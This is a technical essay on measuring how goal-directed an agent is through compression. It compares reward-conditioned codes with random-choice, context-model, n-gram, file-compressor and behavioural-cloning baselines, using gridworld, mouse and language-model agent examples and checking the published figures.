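An observer often doesn't know which utility function to test. The paper's example is a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. MEG for a class of utility functions is the highest score of any function in the class. The observer can also choose a set of target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and allow every utility function of those variables. For the mouse, there are effectively three: utility is higher with the cheese, higher without it, or the same either way.

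MEG leaves out the 1.1 nats needed to specify which of the three utilities is used. The mouse saves 0.19 nats per run, so its total saving exceeds 1.1 nats on the sixth run, not counting any nats needed to specify β. A table with a separate utility for each of 40 squares takes 200 bits (139 nats) at 5 bits per utility. Fitting such a table to a finite record also inflates the score by roughly half a nat per fitted number, so a random walker could appear to save about 20 nats.

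The choice of variables affects which goals can show up. If an agent takes instructions, its behaviour looks purposeful only when the target variables include the instruction, because the agent pursues different outcomes under different instructions. The choice matters less for distant goals, which can show up in nearer variables. Suppose the mouse cares only about being well fed next week, and its choice affects next week only through the cheese. Each state of the cheese then has an expected value for next week, which defines a utility function over cheese. The paper proves that the score for the cheese is at least as high as the score for next week. An observer cannot tell from the score whether the mouse values the cheese for itself.

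The algorithm searches a class by adjusting the utility function and β together. In each round, it computes the soft-optimal policy for the current utility, then raises the utility of states that the agent visits more often than this policy does and lowers the others. The search can get stuck at a local optimum, so its result is only a lower bound on MEG.

### The CliffWorld experiments

The experiments use CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on a cliff along the top row. At each step, with probability 0.3, wind carries it one square further up than it meant to go. The agent gets a reward of 10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 on any other. One set of scores uses this reward, and the other uses the best utility over states that a small neural network could find, averaged over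 several searches from random starting points.

The first table covers optimal agents. The goal region grows from one square to four, along the top row and the last column, and each agent is optimal for its own version of the reward.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward (nats) | MEG for the best utility found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
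| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

A saving of 37.8 nats is equivalent to perfectly predicting about 27 choices among four moves. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, the score for the true reward falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and a good performance is weaker evidence of a goal. Most of the fall, 16.4 nats, comes when the second goal square is added. A tie between two equally good moves adds 0.69 nats to the record, so about 24 ties would account for this drop. Ties could easily arise after the agent arrives, when it can either stay on one goal square or step to the other.

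However, the score rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the fourth square is added. Randomness can't explain the rise, because the calculation for a known reward has no random element. The search for β may be responsible. An optimal agent's best β is infinite, so the algorithm approaches the score from below and may stop at different distances from the limit. The four optimal agents also move differently, and a larger goal region doesn't necessarily lead to more ties on the squares where the agent spends its time.

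The second column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, as maps of the squares it visits show for the four-square region. A utility that rewards only those squares therefore predicts the moves better than the reward for which the agent is optimal, by 16.5 nats in the last row. The shortest code uses a narrower goal than the true one, so a sender looking for short messages would never find the true reward.

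In the first row, the search scored 34.3 nats and the true reward scored 37.8. If the network can represent the true reward, the best utility in the class scores at least 37.8, so the search fell short by at least 3.5 nats on average. A low score for a class of goals can therefore mean that the search failed to find the best one.

Even the optimal agent's compression gain is modest at first, once we subtract the nats needed to describe the reward. Marking each of the 40 squares as goal, cliff or neither takes 44 nats. This leaves a gain of −6 nats after one run and +32 after two, not counting the nats needed to encode the three reward values.

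The second experiment keeps the reward fixed and makes the agent worse. With probability ε it does something other than follow the optimal policy.

| ε | MEG for the true reward (nats) | MEG for the best utility found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
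| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

The paper reports that both scores decline towards zero as the agent becomes more random. The rate of decline suggests that ε is the total probability of the wrong moves, as Orseau and colleagues define it. With four moves, the agent would then be completely random at ε = 0.75 and would avoid the best move at higher values. That would explain why the first column is lowest at 0.8 and rises slightly at 0.9, since MEG is also positive when an agent systematically avoids the best move.

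The 2.4 in the first row is surprisingly low, and the paper doesn't discuss it. An agent that takes the best move nine times in ten is very predictable to anyone who knows the reward. Encoding its moves with the right noise model saves 0.95 nats per step compared with random choice, and a run must last at least 28 steps for the optimal agent to reach 37.8 nats. Using the true reward could therefore save about 27 nats, and the reported MEG is less than a tenth of that.

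The likely reason is that the agent slips as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, and a few falls that lose a lot of utility pull the best β towards zero, as in the earlier one-step example. This is an inference from the set-up, not a result in the paper. The second column supports it. A freely chosen utility function can make all slips lose about the same amount of utility, and with such a function the same exponential formula saves 26.1 nats. It would be a mistake to read that utility as the agent's goal, because it probably understates how bad the cliff is.

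### A habit also beats random choice

MEG measures the evidence for a goal against the hypothesis that the agent acts at random. Few people believe a mouse acts at random, so rejecting that hypothesis tells them little. Psychologists instead distinguish goal-directed behaviour, which depends on the value of its outcomes, from habit, which is automatic and hardly responds to that value. A habit also shortens the record of an agent's actions, as with the robot that kept bumping into a wall.

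We can extend the mouse example to include a habit. Each score below is the number of nats saved per run, using utilities that depend either on whether the mouse gets the cheese or on which side it ends up.

| Mouse | Utility of getting the cheese | Utility of the side |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
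| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score if the observer allows utilities over sides. The score is the same whether the mouse likes the left side or turns left whatever happens. A robot that keeps one hand on the wall would beat random choice for the same reason.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* answers a similar objection with the restriction mentioned earlier, which allows only utilities over chosen variables that exclude the agent's own actions. In the table, this works if the observer picks the cheese column, where the left-turning mouse scores zero. But the side on which the mouse ends up is a fact about the world, so excluding actions doesn't exclude the second column. In most gridworlds, successive states reveal the action, so they also reveal a habit of movement. The observer has to know beforehand that cheese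 is something a mouse might want and the left side is not, which is much of what the measurement was supposed to find out.

A goal can also be specified at different levels of detail. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether a tennis player aims to win or to win within a certain number of minutes. They see no general way to separate a goal from a more finely specified version of it, and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, only a sign of how well a formal model fits a system. Their argument is strongest against a score with no penalty for stating the goal. Every utility over coarse variables is also a utility over finer ones, so adding detail can never lower MEG for a class of utilities. With a penalty, extra detail has to save more nats than it takes to state. This limits how detailed a goal can usefully be,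 although it doesn't settle which language to state the goal in.

The score also depends on the situations in the record. If the cheese is always on the left, the mouse that seeks cheese and the mouse that turns left make identical moves, and both score 0.69 in either column. They can be told apart only by moving the cheese. The paper acknowledges that its measure covers only the situations the agent actually meets, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in the first state and so end up in different parts of the environment. It suggests that deliberately changing the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leaves this to later work.

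Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran tests of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model saw a whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The researchers reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal, which doesn't change the difficulty. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's accuracy. A preference for one direction would have helped in some versions and hurt in others, so the result is evidence against that simple habit. A comparison with random choice can't provide such evidence.

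In a second test, the model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. A code that specifies only the goal square treats these moves as ordinary errors. Specifying the key as well would shorten the record a little, whether the model has the key as a goal or is only carrying over a habit of collecting keys.

### Measuring reward instead of codelength

Random choice can also serve as the zero point for a score that involves no code. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that MEG and similar measures confuse pursuing a goal with being good at it. They ask how much of its ability a model uses:

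$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{model}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{capable}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Each *R* is an average return, where a return is the total reward in a task, and *R*<sub>capable</sub> is the return the model would get by using its abilities in full. A score of 1 means the model does use them in full, 0 means it does no better than random choice, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 means the researchers misjudged its abilities.

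In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it can measure each block as often as it likes with a noisy ruler. The researchers first tested how accurately the model estimates the height of a single block when it has nothing else to do. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that look tallest. Suppose a random pair of blocks is 15 cm tall on average, the simulated builder reaches 17 cm and the model reaches 16.5 cm. The model then scores 0.75, because it beats random choice by 1.5 cm and the simulated builder beats it by 2 cm.

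All eight models, queried in March and April 2025, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. None clearly reached full goal-directedness on this task, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

The two measures can give very different results. A model that deliberately builds the shortest tower gets a negative GD and a high MEG, while a clumsy model that does its best can have a GD of 1 and a MEG near zero. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that accounting for capability could resolve their odd cases, such as a stone that supposedly wants cheese. But a stone's best return equals its random return, so its GD is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, whereas its MEG is zero.

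GD depends only on return, so it doesn't give a number of bits or show whether the reward predicts the model's individual moves. It also doesn't identify habits. A model that always measures every block five times gets the same score as one that stops when it is sure, if their towers are equally tall. Everitt and colleagues had this problem with another test, which counts how many measurements a model takes before it answers. Some weaker models got stuck repeating the same measurement, and the count could not distinguish this from persistence.

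## Pattern models and file compressors as the baseline

A wall-following robot's actions can be compressed better than random choices even though the robot pursues no goal, so a baseline that can learn habits is a harder test for the reward-conditioned code. A context model, for example, sorts the steps of a record by a few features of the situation, counts the agent's actions in each kind of situation, and gives short codewords to the common ones. Orseau and colleagues use such a model for the "device" side of their comparison and test it against a reward-conditioned code on six trajectories in a small gridworld.

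### Coding actions by counting

The system in the gridworld moves up, down, left or right among walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. The context of a step is the last action and the kind of cell that lies ahead in that direction (a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons), which gives 4 × 6 = 24 contexts. A fixed rule such as "keep going, and turn left at a wall" assigns one action to each context. There are 4<sup>24</sup> such rules, about 280 trillion, so specifying one takes 48 bits, or 33 nats. The context model learns from the record instead, so contexts that never come up add nothing to the codelength.

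Each context starts as if every action had already happened there once. If context *c* has come up *T<sub>c</sub>* times so far and action *i* followed in *T<sub>c,i</sub>* of them, the model gives action *i* this probability the next time:

$$\frac{T_{c,i}+1}{T_c+4}$$

Multiplying these over all the steps, with *T* now standing for the final counts, gives the probability of the whole record:

$$P(\text{actions}) = \prod_{c} \frac{3!\;\prod_{i} T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+3)!}$$

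Only the counts matter, not the order of the actions. Orseau and colleagues derive the same formula by averaging over every possible set of four action probabilities in each context, much as their reward-conditioned code averages over the slip rate.

The paper also gives the counts for a system that moves at random, so the code length can be worked out by hand. With a wall ahead after a move up, the system went right all four times. The model gives these four actions the probabilities 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and 4/7. Their product is 1/35, so the actions take 3.56 nats, 2 fewer than with the uniform code. This saving is luck, since the actions were random. With a wall ahead after a move left, the system went up twice, down twice and left twice. The model gives this sequence a probability of 1/7,560, so it takes 8.93 nats, 0.6 more than with the uniform code. The total for all eight contexts that occurred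 is 141.64 nats, which matches the published figure.

### From two codelengths to "agent" or "device"

With the equal prior odds that Orseau and colleagues assume, the two codelengths, in nats, give the probability that the system is an agent:

$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(L_{\text{device}}-L_{\text{agent}})}}$$

The formula gives a probability of one half that the system is an agent when the two codelengths are equal, and 95% when the agent description is 3 nats shorter. An observer who thinks devices are ten times as common as agents would first subtract ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from the agent description's advantage.

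The agent description is the epsilon-greedy code from earlier, averaged over the four balloons as possible goals, so its codelength includes specifying which balloon is the goal. The table also gives the uniform code for the three trajectories whose step counts appear in the paper. All codelengths are in nats.

| Trajectory | Uniform code | Context model (device) | Reward-conditioned code (agent) | Gain over uniform code | Gain over context model |
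|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles, 25 steps | 34.7 | 18.01 | 37.48 | −2.8 | −19.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | not known | 18.16 | 11.31 | not known | +6.9 |
| Takes a slow route to a balloon, 66 steps | 91.5 | 83.53 | 72.04 | +19.5 | +11.5 |
| Follows walls | not known | 20.09 | 45.55 | not known | −25.5 |
| Switches balloons on the way | not known | 64.49 | 30.30 | not known | +34.2 |
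| Moves at random, 100 steps | 138.6 | 141.64 | 144.11 | −5.5 | −2.5 |

In the circles case, the reward-conditioned code is worse than random choice. Every lap ends where it began, so half of the moves lead towards any given balloon and half lead away from it. Specifying a balloon as the goal therefore predicts almost nothing, and the code still needs a few nats for the slip rate. The moves are easy for the context model to predict. On a loop of four squares with nothing in the way, four contexts come up in turn, and in 24 moves each comes up six times with the same action. That takes 4.43 nats per context, or 17.7 in total, close to the 18.01 in the table.

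The slow route is a better test because the behaviour is neither a simple pattern nor a direct route to the goal. The system took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, and the fastest path takes 36. If it never bumped into a wall, 51 of its moves brought it closer and 15 took it further away. Naming the balloons saves 19.5 nats compared with random choice, which amounts to odds of about 280 million to one. Compared with the context model, it saves 11.5 nats, or odds of about 98,000 to one. The other 8 nats, about two fifths of the apparent evidence for the goal, come from using random choice as the baseline. The context model saves those 8 nats without mentioning a balloon, probably because even a wandering system tends to keep going down a corridor.

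The choice of context model matters most on the straight run. Orseau and colleagues remark that the device description of this run is still relatively simple, and the agent description wins by 6.9 nats (odds of about 940 to one), the smallest margin of its three wins. They describe their devices as fixed rules with occasional errors, but their formula gives equal weight to every mixture of four actions, and few of those mixtures resemble a fixed rule, so a firm habit takes many nats to encode. A code that names one action for each context it meets, and shares one slip rate among all of them, would need at most 8.8 nats for the 24-move loop instead of 17.7. That saving of about 9 nats is larger than the margin on the straight run. Whether the agent description would still win on the straight run depends on how many contexts the path goes through, but its 7-nat lead over this particular context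 model doesn't show that it beats habits in general.

For the system that switches balloons, the result of the comparison depends on which goals are allowed. The context model's code is 27.7 nats shorter than the 92.14-nat code that must stick to one balloon, but 34.2 nats longer than the code that allows switches. Only the agent side was extended to allow switches. The device side would need the same extension for a system that turned right at walls for a while and then began to turn left, because the context model keeps averaging its old counts with the new ones.

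On the random trajectory, the posterior probability of "device" is 92%, although the system follows no rule. The uniform code is shorter than both descriptions and would take about 95% of the probability if it were a third candidate with the same prior. The printed counts also add up to only 99 actions, presumably because the first action has no previous action to serve as context. Encoding the first action with the uniform code would add 1.39 nats to the context model's code length. If the reward-conditioned code covers all 100 actions, this correction lowers the probability of "device" from 92% to 75%.

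### An inconsistency in the wall-following result

For each trajectory, the paper also gives the negative logarithm of each description's posterior probability. For the losing description, this number should almost exactly equal the difference between the two codelengths. The two match for the straight run (6.85), the slow route (11.49) and the switching system (34.18). For the circles, the paper gives 19.40 but the difference is 19.47, which could be a one-digit typo.

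For the wall-following system, however, the difference is 45.55 − 20.09 = 25.46, but the paper prints 17.24. Rounding cannot explain a gap of 8.2 nats, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong, and we can't tell which from the published table. The odds in favour of "device" are about 31 million to one if the posterior is right, and about 110 billion to one if the codelengths are right. The verdict is the same either way, but the discrepancy makes this trajectory unsuitable for comparing the size of the effect across trajectories.

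Orseau and colleagues concede that one may be tempted to describe this system as wanting to avoid walls. Their code couldn't express that goal because it only rewarded reaching a balloon. The 25.5 nats are therefore evidence against only four particular goals. "Turn at a wall" is a very short description of the record, but a different reward might still compress it.

### Models that use only the actions

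An n-gram model predicts each action from the few actions before it and does not use the surroundings. If it did not use the cell ahead, the context model above would be a 2-gram model, which uses only the previous action. Using more past actions can catch longer patterns, but with four possible actions, the last five can form 1,024 different contexts. Most of these would never come up in a record of 100 steps, and coding the first action in any context takes 1.39 nats, the same as random choice.

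The same problem appeared with real animals in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*. Nineteen mice each had access for seven hours to a maze that forks six times and ends in 64 dead ends. A mouse has three options at every junction, so the uniform code needs 1.585 bits per decision. The researchers predicted each decision from the places the mouse had just visited. Models with a fixed memory began to fail on new data once the memory exceeded two places, because most longer histories occurred once or never. A model that kept a long history only where it had occurred often enough did best, at 1.237 bits per decision.

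These figures cover only exploration. The researchers left out the direct runs to the water and to the exit as fully predictable, but naming a goal would compress those runs the most.

Even the exploration looks purposeful. The mice found half of the dead ends in about 83 visits to dead ends, while a random walker needs about 139. But a simulated walker with just four turning biases copied from the mouse, including a tendency to alternate left and right turns, was about 87% as efficient as the mouse. An observer who considered only random choice and a goal of surveying the maze would probably credit the mouse with a plan, although a memory of the last move explains most of the behaviour.

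The researchers also tried file compressors on the sequence of places, and the best of them, bzip2, did 43% worse than their models. Relative to a baseline of 1.237 bits per decision, that is about 1.77 bits, more than random choice takes. The compressor had no map, so it also had to learn from the data which places are neighbours.

Many file compressors belong to the Lempel-Ziv family, which replaces a repeated stretch of data with a reference to an earlier copy, such as "go back 12 symbols and copy 8". Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain how to use any compressor as a probability model. A file compressed to *L* bits gets probability 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, and the number of bits added by one more symbol gives that symbol's probability. The compressed length can therefore be used as the first term of the compression gain, but the result is misleading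 on short records.

File compressors do poorly on short records partly because of fixed overhead. A gzip file has at least 18 bytes of header and checksum, while a record of 20 moves at 2 bits each takes only 5 bytes. Delétang and colleagues observe that a header can be larger than the compressed data, so they counted it only once per dataset. Even so, gzip reduced a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 32.3% of their size in one pass, but only to 48.1% when it restarted every 2,048 bytes. For LZMA2, the method in the 7zip program, the figures were 23.0% and 50.0%. Restarting makes compression worse because the compressor has no earlier data to refer back to, and most behavioural records are shorter than 2,048 bytes.

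The storage format can also make the moves look more compressible than they are. If a file stores each move as an 8-bit letter, a compressor can remove up to three quarters of it just because there are only four letters. The right comparison is with 2 bits per move.

Lempel-Ziv methods also learn slowly. *Estimating the Entropy of Binary Time Series* (Gao, Kontoyiannis and Bienenstock, 2008) compared several ways of estimating the fewest bits per symbol needed to encode a sequence. Bias, the amount by which an estimate is too high or too low on average, was the main source of error in all of them. For the Lempel-Ziv estimates, the bias shrinks roughly like 1/log *n*, where *n* is the length of the sequence, so halving the bias at 1,000 symbols takes a million symbols. For context-tree weighting, the bias shrinks faster, like (log *n*)/*n*.

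Context-tree weighting is a context model that averages over every way of dividing the recent past into contexts, rather than fixing them in advance. For example, one division might look back one symbol after a 0 and three symbols after a 1. The method gives more weight to divisions with fewer contexts. For a binary sequence generated from four contexts, it needs at most 33 more bits for 1,000 symbols than a code that knew the contexts and their probabilities beforehand. It was consistently the most accurate method in simulations by Gao and colleagues, who note that it can give useful results on small data sets. This makes it a much stronger action-only baseline than gzip.

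*Adaptive Context Tree Weighting* (2012) points out that standard context-tree weighting assumes a source whose statistics stay the same, so the algorithm may do poorly when they change. An agent's statistics can change when it is still learning or switches goals. Part of a reward-conditioned code's lead over context-tree weighting on such an agent may therefore come from the code's switching prior rather than from modelling the agent's goals.

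### Equal side information

A more basic flaw of all the action-only baselines is that they ignore the states, which the reward-conditioned code uses. Suppose the mouse that always goes to the cheese makes 100 runs, with the cheese on the left in 50 and on the right in 50, in random order. A model that only counts left and right turns needs 71.4 nats, slightly more than the uniform code's 69.3. A reward-conditioned code needs 5.7 nats, 1.1 to choose among "seeks cheese", "avoids cheese" and "doesn't care", and 4.6 for the unknown slip rate. That is 65.7 nats fewer than the counting model.

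If the counting model also has the side of the cheese as context, it learns "cheese left, go left" and "cheese right, go right" and encodes the mouse's actions in 7.9 nats, without representing a goal. Knowing where the cheese is therefore accounts for 63.5 nats of the 65.7-nat gain, and naming the goal accounts for the other 2.2. A goal-based model that beat an n-gram model or gzip on this record would only show that the mouse reacts to the cheese.

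Information theory has a name for the part that comes from the states. The directed information from the states *S* to the actions *A* is

$$I(S^n \to A^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(S^i;\, A_i \mid A^{i-1})$$

Each term measures how much the states up to step *i* tell us about action *i* if we already know the earlier actions. *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (Permuter, Kim and Weissman, 2009) shows that their sum is the value of causal side information in step-by-step compression, where "causal" means that the receiver knows the states up to step *i*, but no later ones, when it decodes action *i*. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as the difference between the minimum rates without and with the states at the receiver. For the cheese mouse, the sum is 0.69 nats per run, the whole length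 of the uniform code.

For a fair measure of compression gain, the reward-based code and the baseline need the same side information, including the states so far, the earlier actions and the map. If the baseline ignores some of this information, as the uniform code does, the gain combines the effect of the reward function with the effect of the extra information. Compressors that use side information already exist. According to *Sharp Second-Order Pointwise Asymptotics for Lossless Compression with Side Information* (2020), most practical ones generalise Lempel-Ziv, and there is also a version of context-tree weighting. The same paper shows that even the best codelength varies from record to record by an amount that grows with the square root of the record's length. Both codes should therefore encode the same record, so that an unusually compressible record shortens both.

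In Orseau and colleagues' definition, both mixtures depend on the same inputs, but their experiment doesn't quite follow this. The reward-conditioned code uses the system's exact square and the whole map, whereas the context model uses one neighbouring cell and the last action. Some of the 11.5-nat gap on the slow route could come from this difference, but giving the context model the exact square would probably not close it. The model would have to learn each square separately, and most squares come up only once or twice on a single 66-step walk.

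In a maze without chance events, the starting square, the map and the past moves determine where the robot is. Its position therefore gives a receiver with unlimited memory no new information, and the directed information is zero. An n-gram model that remembers only two moves cannot retrace the route, so it still does much worse if it ignores the position. The theorem applies to the best possible code, but a practical baseline needs the states written out in a form it can use.

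### Reward-seeking behaviour that follows a pattern

A good pattern model can also match or beat the reward-conditioned code when the agent does pursue a reward. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, trained simulated bodies to walk, run and swim while keeping their actions predictable. Their agents maximise an adjusted reward:

$$\tilde r = r - \alpha\,\big[\ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \phi(a_t \mid \text{recent actions})\big]$$

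Here π is the agent's policy, φ is a model that predicts the next action from the recent ones, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket is the number of extra nats needed to encode the action with φ instead of π. Training therefore pushes the agent towards behaviour that an observer could encode almost as well without the states as with them.

One version uses a small neural network for φ and trains it alongside the agent. Another instead uses LZ4, a fast Lempel-Ziv file compressor, and penalises an action by how much it lengthens the compressed file. In eight tasks, the LZ4 agent learned at least as well as a standard algorithm without the sequence penalty, and often faster. The agent with the learned φ received about 75% as much reward as the LZ4 agent in the hopping, running and walking tasks, but had the highest reward per bit of information in five of the eight tasks. The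 learned-φ agent kept some joints at a constant setting and switched others between two extremes.

Saanum and colleagues then had the trained agent choose the first 15 actions of a run, and either the neural network φ or LZ4 generated the rest without access to the state of the body. On the running tasks for the cheetah and walker bodies, LZ4 collected almost as much reward as the network, and more than models without memory. In a swimming task, the network did worse than random actions until it received 25 opening actions instead of 15. These agents had learned from reward, yet a file compressor could continue their behaviour well enough to earn some. So if a reward function compressed such an agent's actions only slightly better than a pattern model did, that would not be evidence that the agent lacks a goal.

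Animals seeking rewards can also behave repetitively or almost randomly. In *Mice adaptively generate choice variability in a deterministic task*, mice that received a reward at every target settled into highly repetitive circular sequences. When the rule changed so that varied sequences earned more rewards, the circles largely disappeared and the choices became close to random. The circular sequences resemble the trajectory that Orseau and colleagues call a prototypical device, and the near-random choices resemble their random one. The mice were collecting rewards in both cases, but a code restricted to "go to this one target" would miss the goal each time.

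In the 8-by-8 room from earlier, a robot that zigzags from one corner to the other takes a shortest path. The reward-conditioned code needs about 23 bits for this single run, 13 of them to choose between equally good moves. A 2-gram model needs 15, because it only has to learn that left follows up and up follows left.

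## Behavioural cloning as the baseline

A context model that keeps separate counts for each exact state of the agent, rather than for a few features of the situation, is a simple form of behavioural cloning. Behavioural cloning fits a policy directly to recorded pairs of states and actions, without inferring a reward. Engineers use it to train robots and self-driving cars from human demonstrations. Because the fitted policy gives every action a probability, it can also be used to encode the agent's actions. It is the strongest ordinary alternative to the reward-conditioned code because it uses the same states and can represent any policy in its class, including that of an agent pursuing a goal.

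### Fitting a policy to a record

The simplest clone is a table that lists, for each state, the fraction of visits on which the agent took each action. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) derives this table as the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. In states the agent never visited, the table gives every action the same probability.

A neural network can replace the table when there are too many states to list. It takes a description of the state as input and outputs a probability for each action. Training adjusts its weights to lower the log loss, the average of −ln *p* over the recorded actions, which equals the codelength per step. Unlike a table, a network can also apply what it learns in one state to similar states.

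*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with this loss, mostly assuming that the class of policies contains the agent's own policy (realizability). If the agent never acts at random and the clone uses the same parameters at every step, the reward that the clone loses relative to the agent shrinks in proportion to log |Π| / *n*, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and *n* is the number of recorded runs. Naming one policy takes log<sub>2</sub> |Π| bits (128 for the maze's lookup table), so how much data a clone needs depends on the length of a policy's description.

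Behavioural cloning needs neither the rules of the environment nor a planner. According to *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), inferring a reward first can generalise better but usually requires a model of the environment and more computation.

### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

The robot that crosses the maze in 20 moves makes each move from a different square, so a table fitted to this record gives every recorded move probability 1. Given the table, the moves take 0 bits, compared with 10.4 bits for the reward-conditioned code (6 for the exit and 4.4 for the moves). But the receiver doesn't have the table and can't decode the moves without it, so the 0 leaves out the bits needed to send it. A robot that wandered at random over 20 different squares would also score 0 with its own table.

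*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) shows by counting that no code can reliably achieve such savings on random data. For 20 random choices among four moves, the probability that any given code, however large its model, needs fewer than 29 bits instead of 40 is at most 1 in 1,024.

They also discuss image classifiers, where the images correspond to states and the labels to actions. A large network can learn randomly assigned labels perfectly. But when they counted the information in such a network's weights, the codelength settled at that of the uniform code.

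### Sending the parameters

A two-part code encodes the clone's parameters, then the actions given those parameters. It resembles the reward-conditioned code, with the policy in place of the reward.

The sender should round the parameters, because if the agent has visited a square *n* times, the probability of each action there can be estimated only to within about 1/√*n*. Only about √*n* values are therefore worth distinguishing, and specifying one takes ½ log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. A cruder code that sends an exact count between 0 and *n* takes log<sub>2</sub>(*n*+1) bits, as *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions* (2016) points out. The maze's policy table has 192 free parameters, so with 100 visits to each square they take about 640 bits after rounding.

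Networks have far more parameters than the data can determine. Blier and Ollivier compare several codes for the labels of two image collections, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (50,000 small photographs). The figures are in thousands of bits and include the bits for the model. The figures for 32-bit weights are lower bounds because they leave out the bits for the labels.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
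|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The variational code is a refined two-part code. Sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution over the weights, and the sender specifies each weight only as precisely as the labels require. For MNIST, the paper's text gives 24.1 thousand bits and its table gives 22.2 thousand, but the difference doesn't affect the comparison. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) extends such codes by letting the sender first transmit parameters of the prior.

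The weakness of a two-part code is that the result depends on how the sender encodes the parameters. An inefficient encoding makes the clone look worse than it is. For example, if a cloned robot controller were encoded at 32 bits per weight, almost any reward function would seem to give a large compression gain.

### Predicting each action before learning from it

The prequential code avoids sending parameters. The receiver starts with an untrained clone and uses its predictions to decode the first action. Both sides then train their copies on that action and use the updated clone for the next action. The copies stay identical because both sides apply the same training procedure to the same data.

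Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, warn against using raw frequencies, because an action that hasn't occurred yet would get probability zero and make the whole codelength infinite. Starting every count in the table at 1, as in the context model, solves the problem. The table then gives each move probability 1/4 on the first visit to any square, so the 20 moves across 20 different squares take 40 bits, and cloning has no advantage over random choice.

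The clone's codelength per step falls towards a final level as the number of steps grows. The area under this learning curve is the total codelength, which *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) divides into the area below the final level and the area between that level and the curve. The second area is the number of extra bits used before the clone has learned the policy.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, relate the prequential codelength to the clone's parameters by subtracting from it the final network's codelength on its own training data. The expected difference is at least the length of a description of the trained weights, under a condition that holds when the network fits its data well without memorising it too strongly. Across 540 networks on CIFAR10, the difference also had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training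 and test loss. For noisy agents, however, it overstates the number of bits due to learning. A network that has memorised the robot's slips encodes them in almost no bits, so subtracting its codelength leaves the agent's randomness in the difference.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) subtract the final clone's loss on new data instead. If the clone hasn't finished learning, this understates the description length due to learning, because the clone is still worse than the best policy in its class.

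The sender and receiver must share the network's architecture, its initial weights, the training method and its settings. The prequential code length leaves out the bits needed to describe these. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) says that these bits should be counted when comparing very different kinds of learning. A planner and a clone are very different, so a fair comparison counts the bits for both programs or for neither.

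Better training also shortens the code. In *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) achieved much shorter codelengths for image labels than earlier work by changing how the networks learned. A reward function's measured gain over a carelessly trained clone could therefore disappear if the clone were trained better.

Large networks predict especially badly at the start of the data. In one CIFAR10 experiment by Blier and Ollivier, the network's predictions beat random choice after 1,000 images, but its total codelength didn't fall below that of the uniform code until 5,000. They call this delay the catch-up phenomenon and reduce it by switching between models. If the reward-conditioned code may switch goals, the clone, like the context model, needs to be able to switch between models too.

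### Scoring on held-out actions

Most machine-learning papers fit a clone to part of the record and report its log-likelihood on the rest. This penalises overfitting, because memorising the agent's slips doesn't help predict new data, but it leaves out the bits needed to describe the clone's parameters. In effect, it assumes the receiver already has the fitted clone.

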